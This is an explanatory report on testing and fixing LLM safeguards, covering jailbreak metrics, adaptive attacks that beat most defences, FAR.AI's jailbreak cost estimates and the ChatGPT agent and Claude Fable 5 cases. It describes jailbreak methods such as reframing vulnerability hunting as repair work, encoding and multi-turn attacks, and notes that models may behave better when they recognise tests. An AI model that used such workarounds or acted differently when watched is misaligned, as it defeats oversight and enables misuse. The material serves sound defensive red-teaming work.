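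FAR.AI had to deal with a similar problem when it counted successful jailbreaks, since ten minor variations on one trick are really one weakness. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measure the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. If every pair of *n* equally weighted attacks has the same overlap *ρ*, their formula for the effective number of attacks simplifies to

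*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 300 variants and an overlap of 10%, the effective number is about 10. If the bank saw no successes, its upper bound would be over 25% instead of 1%. This is a rough guide, because two attacks can share techniques without succeeding or failing together. But 30 attacks with nothing in common would give a bound of about 10%, so they might well be a better test than 300 paraphrases.

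Attackers also learn from failed tries. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single messages with multi-turn attacks. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5. Persistence alone could explain the increase on GPT-5.4, since at least one of ten independent messages would succeed about 24% of the time. But the rate fell on all three of Amazon's Nova models, and extra independent tries could not lower it. The bank therefore has to test long conversations too, because it cannot calculate their risk from tests of single messages.

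The bank should also retest with exactly the settings its customers will use, because settings can affect how often attacks succeed. Multi-turn attacks on one Grok model succeeded about 45 percentage points less often when its reasoning mode was on.

Dependence between tries can also help the defender, because account monitoring may stop an attacker after 30 failures.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

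Reading 9,000 replies by hand is tedious, so blue teams usually have software judge them. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic judges the same 1,040 replies from two small models under the same kind of attack. A human annotator put the attack's success rate at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

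The judges disagreed partly because they defined success differently. One counted every reply that contained no refusal phrase, even an obvious joke. Other differences were errors, as when a judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The cutoff also mattered. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough but 1.3% if only a 5 counted. A blue team that changed its judge or cutoff between the first test and the retest could report a large improvement even if the model had not improved.

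Checking the judge against people is also worthwhile. FAR.AI did this with 600 replies and found that its judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. If the bank's judge were equally unreliable, finding no successes in 300 tries would allow a true success rate of up to about 1.3%, not 1%. The judge would also probably raise about seven false alarms in 300 safe replies, and someone would have to read them.

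### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Fixes tend to do worst against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had been near zero, but the earlier tests had used either a fixed list of attacks or general-purpose attack programs that weren't adapted to the defence.

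The new tests used four kinds of attacker. One program used the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a prompt would help the attack. An LLM learned to write better attacks through reinforcement learning. A search program kept the most promising attacks, had an LLM alter them, and repeated the process. The fourth kind was human, with more than 500 people taking part in an online competition. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack it thought most likely to work.

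| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Further training of the model | Circuit breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; Meta SecAlign, 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, over 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

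On a standard set of prompt injections, by contrast, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%.

Keeping MELON's design secret helped, but most attacks still succeeded. The search program beat the defence 76% of the time without details of how it worked, and 95% of the time with them.

On a selection of the tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven because there were hundreds of contestants, but thousands of people may try to break a real product.

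Defenders can reply that these attackers had unusual advantages. The team assumed the attackers had plenty of computing power, and said it was not studying how hard each defence was to break. When the search program attacked filters, it received each filter's confidence score, which the bank would never show a customer. Real attackers have limited budgets, and their failed attempts may expose them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a statement from FAR.AI, describes a race between an attacker who tries one model after another and the security staff who might notice.

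This is a good argument for the bank, and Nasr and colleagues think filters help stop unsophisticated attackers. The argument is weaker for weapons and serious cybercrime, where an attacker may be able to afford a few days of rented processors. The contestants also succeeded with limited information.

Developers themselves have since made more use of adaptive attackers, as OpenAI did with Atlas. An MIT Technology Review article, *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, names OpenAI's GPT-Red as one such attacker. It also reports an objection from Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher, that no list of things to avoid can be complete. Attack methods have improved too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

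### Measuring the effort

If almost any defence can be beaten, a more useful test is how much effort that takes. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for each of the leading developers' models.

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose the combinations for 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half of a domain's requests, FAR.AI tried it on 24 more, and if it passed that round too, on the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least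 one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It comes from the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the share of attacks that work when none of those tried has succeeded. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or no universal jailbreak may exist among these combinations.

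The prices depend heavily on the method. FAR.AI spent an average of $24 per jailbreak it found for cyber requests on Grok 4.5. After discounting near-duplicates, Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker would spend $206 to find and confirm a first jailbreak in the same domain. The models ranked in the same order under all the assumptions the team tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

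FAR.AI's launch statement also overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. The expert-designed attacks had included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI seems to have fixed something. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A company that retested only biology would have concluded that its safeguards were much better.

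The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out adaptive attacks. Adam Gleave said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Even so, he has recently become less pessimistic about defences.

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in expert time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, the institute's Xander Davies said the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse had risen from 10 minutes to about 7 hours between two models released six months apart. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, gives this as a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Davies also described a single model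 that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biology but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, so a developer that quotes the time for its best-defended subject may give a misleading impression of the rest.

Seven hours of an expert's time costs about $1,050 at $150 an hour, the rate in the earlier comparison of human and AI researchers. That is far below FAR.AI's $14,000, though the figures involve different models and are not directly comparable. Still, a skilled person who adapts may well find a jailbreak more cheaply than software that tries random combinations. The bank could use both measures. If its tester needed ten minutes to break the assistant before the fix, and three testers who know about the fix each fail after a full day, the bank has learned something useful, though not that the assistant is unbreakable.

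### Harmless questions and everyday jobs

Researchers rarely measure how a defence affects ordinary users. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate and only three measured usefulness. A blue team that measures only attack success could miss serious damage to its product.

The bank can write look-alikes by changing each attack just enough to make it harmless. For example, "Which fund should I put my savings in?" becomes "Which fund are my savings in?" Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because a model may answer too vaguely to be useful without formally refusing.

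It is best to put the same questions to the old and new versions. Suppose the bank tries 500, and the new version refuses 12 that the old one answered but answers 2 that the old one refused. If the fix had no effect on refusals, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The fix has therefore probably caused extra refusals, with a net increase of about 2% of the questions. If 1,000 customers ask questions like these each day, the assistant will turn away about 20 more of them, compared with the 15 bad recommendations it used to give. The bank might still accept that trade, but it should know these figures when it decides.

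A harmless request may be identical to the attack, as with penetration testing. In the June 2026 dispute over AI and cybersecurity, the contested prompts asked a model to fix bugs and write tests for the repairs. Willison quoted a commenter who argued that this ability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". When the harmless request and the attack are identical, a look-alike test can only measure how many honest users a block would affect.

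To test ordinary ability, the bank should use tasks its customers need, such as opening a complaint or finding a payment. A general language-model benchmark could miss a broken complaint form. The bank also needs enough tasks to notice a moderate decline. If the original and fixed versions each complete about 90% of 500 tasks, chance can produce a difference of nearly 4 percentage points. Using the same tasks for both versions usually narrows this margin.

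### Fixes that were missing or did not last

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. FAR.AI then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two attacks that FAR.AI developed took 45 and 150 minutes to prepare, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

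A company that tested only direct requests would have recorded a perfect score for a model with almost no protection against a public jailbreak. The jailbreak left the model nearly as capable as before in biology, chemistry and coding, so an attacker would have lost little by using it.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek tried and failed to fix the weakness or never tried. The company can still add filters to its own API, which Struppek and colleagues used for the tests, but the filters would not cover copies of the model people have already downloaded.

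Closed models can have similar problems. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described Inception, a jailbreak that used fictional scenarios and affected several companies' services. A researcher who had worked with colleagues at CERT later wrote about it in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report on that article, the researcher had found seven ways to jailbreak LLMs, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both as "resolved" after the researcher reported them. Shortly before the company's stock-market launch in late 2026, the researcher tried Inception again and found the same prompts still worked. The researcher also says Anthropic did not reply to the new reports.

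This is one person's account, and it has several possible explanations. Anthropic's fix may never have covered those prompts, or it may have worked until a new model or filter undid it. The fix may also have only made the attack succeed less often, so a tester who kept trying would eventually get through. "Resolved" could even mean that someone had decided to accept the risk. If Anthropic had published a success rate when it called the problem resolved, outsiders could tell these cases apart. But it is hard to excuse identical prompts still working, because even a simple blocklist can stop an exact string.

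### Regression tests

A regression test is a stored test that the blue team reruns after every change to check whether an old weakness has returned. Software engineers have long used such tests for bugs. For an LLM product, the team should rerun them after changes such as a new model, an edited system prompt, a retrained filter or a new tool. The bank should also rerun its tests on a schedule, because the developer may change the model even when the bank has changed nothing.

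For each finding, the bank would store the original conversation, some variants, the look-alikes, the settings, the judge and its cutoff. Timm and colleagues recommend turning discovered jailbreaks into reusable templates so the team can insert new requests each time. A template also covers prompts similar to the original.

The bank also needs a rule for when to investigate. In ordinary software, one failed test usually means a bug is back. But an attack on an LLM may still work 1% of the time after a successful fix, so one success in 100 tries is unsurprising. The bank could, for example, rerun each stored attack 100 times and investigate if five or more attempts succeed.

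| True success rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% (the fix still works) | 0.3% |
| 5% (the fix has weakened) | 56% |
| 15% (the original weakness is back) | Over 99.9% |

This rule would almost certainly catch a full return of the bank's original weakness, but it would miss a partial return nearly half the time. More tries would reduce those misses. The bank also has to allow for more false alarms as its collection of attacks grows. With 50 stored attacks, about one in six reruns of the collection would raise at least one false alarm. The team could check an alarm by running the attack that triggered it another 1,000 times.

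The bank should keep some variants away from the people who build its filters, so that nobody trains on them, and add new ones when customers or testers find them. It should also make the tests look like ordinary use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to tell a test from real deployment, so a model may behave better in a test than with customers. The bank could reduce this risk by placing each attack in the middle of a realistic conversation about an overdraft or a lost card, and sending it through the website that customers use.

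## Two cases from report to fix

The bank's finding is invented, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the press have published enough about two real cases to follow them through the same steps. In 2025, government testers privately reported weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, and the public heard about them only after OpenAI had made its fixes. In 2026, a report about Claude Fable 5 reached the White House, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all its users for nearly three weeks.

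### ChatGPT agent: a takeover fixed in a day

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run code, read files that a user had connected to it, and use websites where the user had logged in. Anyone who took control of the agent could therefore pose as the user on those sites. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, found a way to do this.

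OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI staff used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system fitted together, and later attacked the released version. They found two software vulnerabilities, using ChatGPT agent to help, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites.

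OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. That speed is understandable, because a chain of attacks fails if any link breaks, and two links in this one were ordinary software flaws that an engineer could locate. OpenAI's account does not describe the fix or report a new success rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the hijacking step would still work with a different pair of flaws.

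OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, without its other safeguards, the model resisted 67% of a difficult set of prompt injections that tried to make it fetch private data and pass it on. An earlier OpenAI browsing agent had resisted 75%. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on other safeguards. It added monitors, trained the agent to ask before sending an email or buying something, and restricted the agent's network access when it ran code. At launch it also turned off the agent's memory of past conversations and made the agent pause on sensitive sites if the user looked at something else. These restrictions made the product less convenient, since a user could not leave it to sort out their email while they did other work.

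### Four rounds on biological weapons

OpenAI was also worried that the agent might help someone make a biological weapon. It had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help, but it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. In May 2025, before the agent was ready, the UK AI Security Institute began looking for universal jailbreaks using an older model and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent.

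OpenAI patched all seven, but when it published the system card, it had not yet shared the updated system with the institute for further testing. The work continued, with roughly weekly meetings, until the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in all.

The institute had far more access than a real attacker would. OpenAI supplied unreleased safeguards, models with some of their protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the monitors that checked the agent's answers. It could also switch off single safeguards so that the testers could examine the others, and it stopped its systems from banning their accounts. Without this access, an outsider would probably have needed much longer to find the same weaknesses.

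OpenAI also hired sixteen testers with relevant PhDs, who sent in 179 submissions. In 25 of these, the testers complained that the agent had refused harmless biology questions. OpenAI rated the submissions against rubrics based on the steps needed to make a weapon, and 16 exceeded its internal thresholds. For each of the 16, the company either made a fix or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The system card doesn't include the number of fixes, which would be useful to know because deciding that the content was allowed changes nothing in the product.

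FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three attacks that each got past some but not all of the defences. It thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models, but warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

That monitoring has two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI tested the second stage on borderline cases and on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so part of the test was a regression test. The monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous content even though this meant blocking some safe uses. Because the examples were chosen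 to be hard, these figures don't show how often the monitor would block an ordinary biology student. OpenAI was also building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

The evidence that the safeguards improved is fairly good, though it comes mostly from OpenAI. The company reports that the UK institute judged them to have become substantially stronger, and that by the end a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. OpenAI tested this by running two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, and its staff banned every active tester. But everyone in that trial was an attacker, so it didn't measure how many innocent users the process would ban.

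The two governments have published much less. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, then refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, does the same. Neither company's post gives attack success rates from before and after the fixes.

### When Anthropic redesigned instead of patching

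Both institutes were also testing Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, but testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew when an attack was getting closer to succeeding.

The two companies' accounts together show how much the right response depends on the weakness.

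| Weakness the testers found | Company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation | OpenAI | Corrected the product's configuration |
| Universal jailbreaks got past the monitors | OpenAI | Strengthened the monitors and measured them against those jailbreaks |
| False statements in the text misled a classifier | Anthropic | Patched the classifier |
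| Codes and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Anthropic | Improved detection of disguised content |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that standard detection missed them | Anthropic | Redesigned the safeguards |

The last finding is the most instructive, because Anthropic decided that the weakness lay in how its safeguards were put together and restructured them to deal with the whole class of attacks. It could have trained its classifiers to recognise that particular encoding, but an attacker could then have invented another. The post doesn't describe the new structure or say how long the work took. Anthropic's later exchange classifier, which reads a request and its reply together, is at least aimed at the same kind of problem.

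A redesign takes longer than a patch and may introduce new weaknesses, so a blue team needs a reason to choose a redesign. A sensible rule is to patch first, have the testers vary the attack, and redesign if the variants keep working. This requires the testers to stay involved after their first report. Anthropic says that sustained work let the institutes find more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would have, and that it was in touch with them daily at critical times.

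### Claude Fable 5: three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In its launch post, Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal".

Outside testers had already bypassed the safeguards. According to SC Media, a firm called Trajectory Labs took five days to get an older model, protected by an early version of the safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The UK AI Security Institute tested the final version and within a few hours found a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to multi-step agent tasks. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal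 jailbreak, and went ahead with the release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
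| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 with looser cybersecurity safeguards |

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 software containing vulnerabilities, some already public and some planted for the test. The model refused to look for security problems, but helped when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. The model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to locate weaknesses. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

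Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day and a half. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies also called. By the government's account, an official spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The formal order arrived in the early evening, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

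The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone, including ordinary American customers, whom the order did not mention. A bank whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost it on a Friday evening with almost no notice, which is a good reason to keep a second model tested and ready.

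### How serious was the flaw?

No shared severity scale existed yet (the CJS draft came afterwards), so the government and Anthropic argued in public about how severe the finding was, each with its own idea of what made a jailbreak serious.

The government was worried about the cyber abilities that the safeguards restricted. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not match Mythos.

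David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest version of the government's case, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The government wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks also thought Anthropic was inconsistent to call a way around its safeguards minor after wanting Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon.

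Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the jailbreak was narrow and had uncovered only a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. The company suspected that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it aimed to keep them narrow or expensive and to catch attackers through monitoring. It kept customers' data for 30 days for that monitoring. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release a model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

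Anthropic later backed up its claim about severity with tests. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced. Testing a model on known and planted flaws can show whether it will look for vulnerabilities, but not whether it would find one that only Fable 5 could spot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The government had reason to want that claim checked before leaving the model online, but a request with a 90-minute deadline and no technical details was a poor way to do it.

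Trust probably mattered as much as the technical question. Officials complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said a quick fix or pause would have avoided the order. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied that the order was connected to it.

### The case for leaving it alone

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that Amazon's researchers had not really bypassed anything. She says that defenders do such repair work every day, and that no developer could block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She adds that attackers could use foreign or open-weight models that US export controls don't cover.

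Moussouris compares the order with rules on "intrusion software" that a group of countries agreed on in 2013. Those rules were worded so broadly that they also covered sharing vulnerability reports, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for defenders. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals, including people at Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the Fable 5 order. The signatories accepted that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said the models were "not uniquely good at these tasks".

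Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, and most of the people who signed the letter had not seen the report. Still, her technical description agrees with Anthropic's later account. Amazon has declined to discuss the matter. Her argument is weaker as a case against having any safeguard in this area, because a model that will repair any file for anyone will also repair code that a criminal has copied from someone else. For the hardest flaws, the criminal may have no other model that can do this.

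### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much they varied, so the figure may not apply to much beyond the reported technique. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, it is harder to see why the model had to be offline while Anthropic replaced them.

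The new classifier wrongly flagged more routine coding and debugging requests, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so the fix did little to keep those flaws from an attacker. It protects people only to the extent that the same technique would have uncovered flaws that are harder to find. Honest programmers whose requests are blocked lose little when the bug is simple and more when it is difficult.

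Moussouris had predicted that a fix would slow defenders down, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she says it did. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so those that most need help are left with the weaker model. She doesn't measure the delay, but Anthropic's admission about debugging supports her claim that there is one. She was less accurate in saying that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed", at least if blocking the reported technique counts as a fix.

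Anthropic made other concessions too. Besides early access to models and safeguards, it promised to provide the government with staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for the testers' research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for jailbreak reports. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to go public, and that investors would not like the risk of the government switching off its models at will.

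Two months later Anthropic relaxed the safeguards. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new version may search for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing or for scanning compiled programs still go to a weaker model. Users of Anthropic's coding agent could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some of that drop comes from permitting work that the old rules blocked rather than from a more accurate classifier. Tests by Anthropic and outside organisations found no jailbreak of critical severity, but less serious ones may exist.

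Customers had pushed for the change. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Whatever the reason, by September anyone could get most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround for in June by asking Fable 5.1 directly. The exception was the exploit, because Anthropic still blocks requests for exploits.

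### A day, a summer and three weeks

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent was arguably the more dangerous of the two findings, since it could have given a stranger control of somebody's accounts. It caused much less trouble, partly because CAISI took it straight to OpenAI, which could fix the product before having to defend itself to anyone. Anthropic had to argue about the severity of its finding while still working out what to do. Kahn notes that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. By the Friday night, Anthropic was publicly describing the technique to show how minor it was. Doing so before a fix would normally be risky, but Fable 5 was already offline.

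The times to fix are not directly comparable. OpenAI took one business day to fix the two software flaws behind one attack, but its work with the UK institute on biological jailbreaks lasted from May to August. Anthropic's 18 days under export controls included negotiations and government testing as well as training a classifier, and the company hasn't said how long the training took. A company that promises to fix every finding within a day is probably thinking of software flaws.

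Outside testing worked better when the testers and the developer had agreed beforehand what counted as a failure. OpenAI's testers were looking for universal jailbreaks on biology, so when they found one, both sides already agreed that it was a failure. Before Fable 5's launch, the UK institute found a jailbreak that seems to have gone further than Amazon's, since it covered exploitation and multi-step work, yet the release went ahead. Three days later, the model was taken off the market because of Amazon's narrower finding. Severity alone can't explain that difference. An independent grader, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, would have been especially useful that week, because the officials did not trust Anthropic's rating and Anthropic did not know what the officials' rating was based on.

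The government had asked for a patch, and it got one that blocked the reported technique. But its stated fear was that adversaries could reach Mythos's abilities through Fable 5, and blocking one technique is little evidence that others would fail. CAISI's tests of the whole set of safeguards and the promise of earlier access to future models addressed that fear more directly, without requiring Anthropic to make the model worse at debugging.
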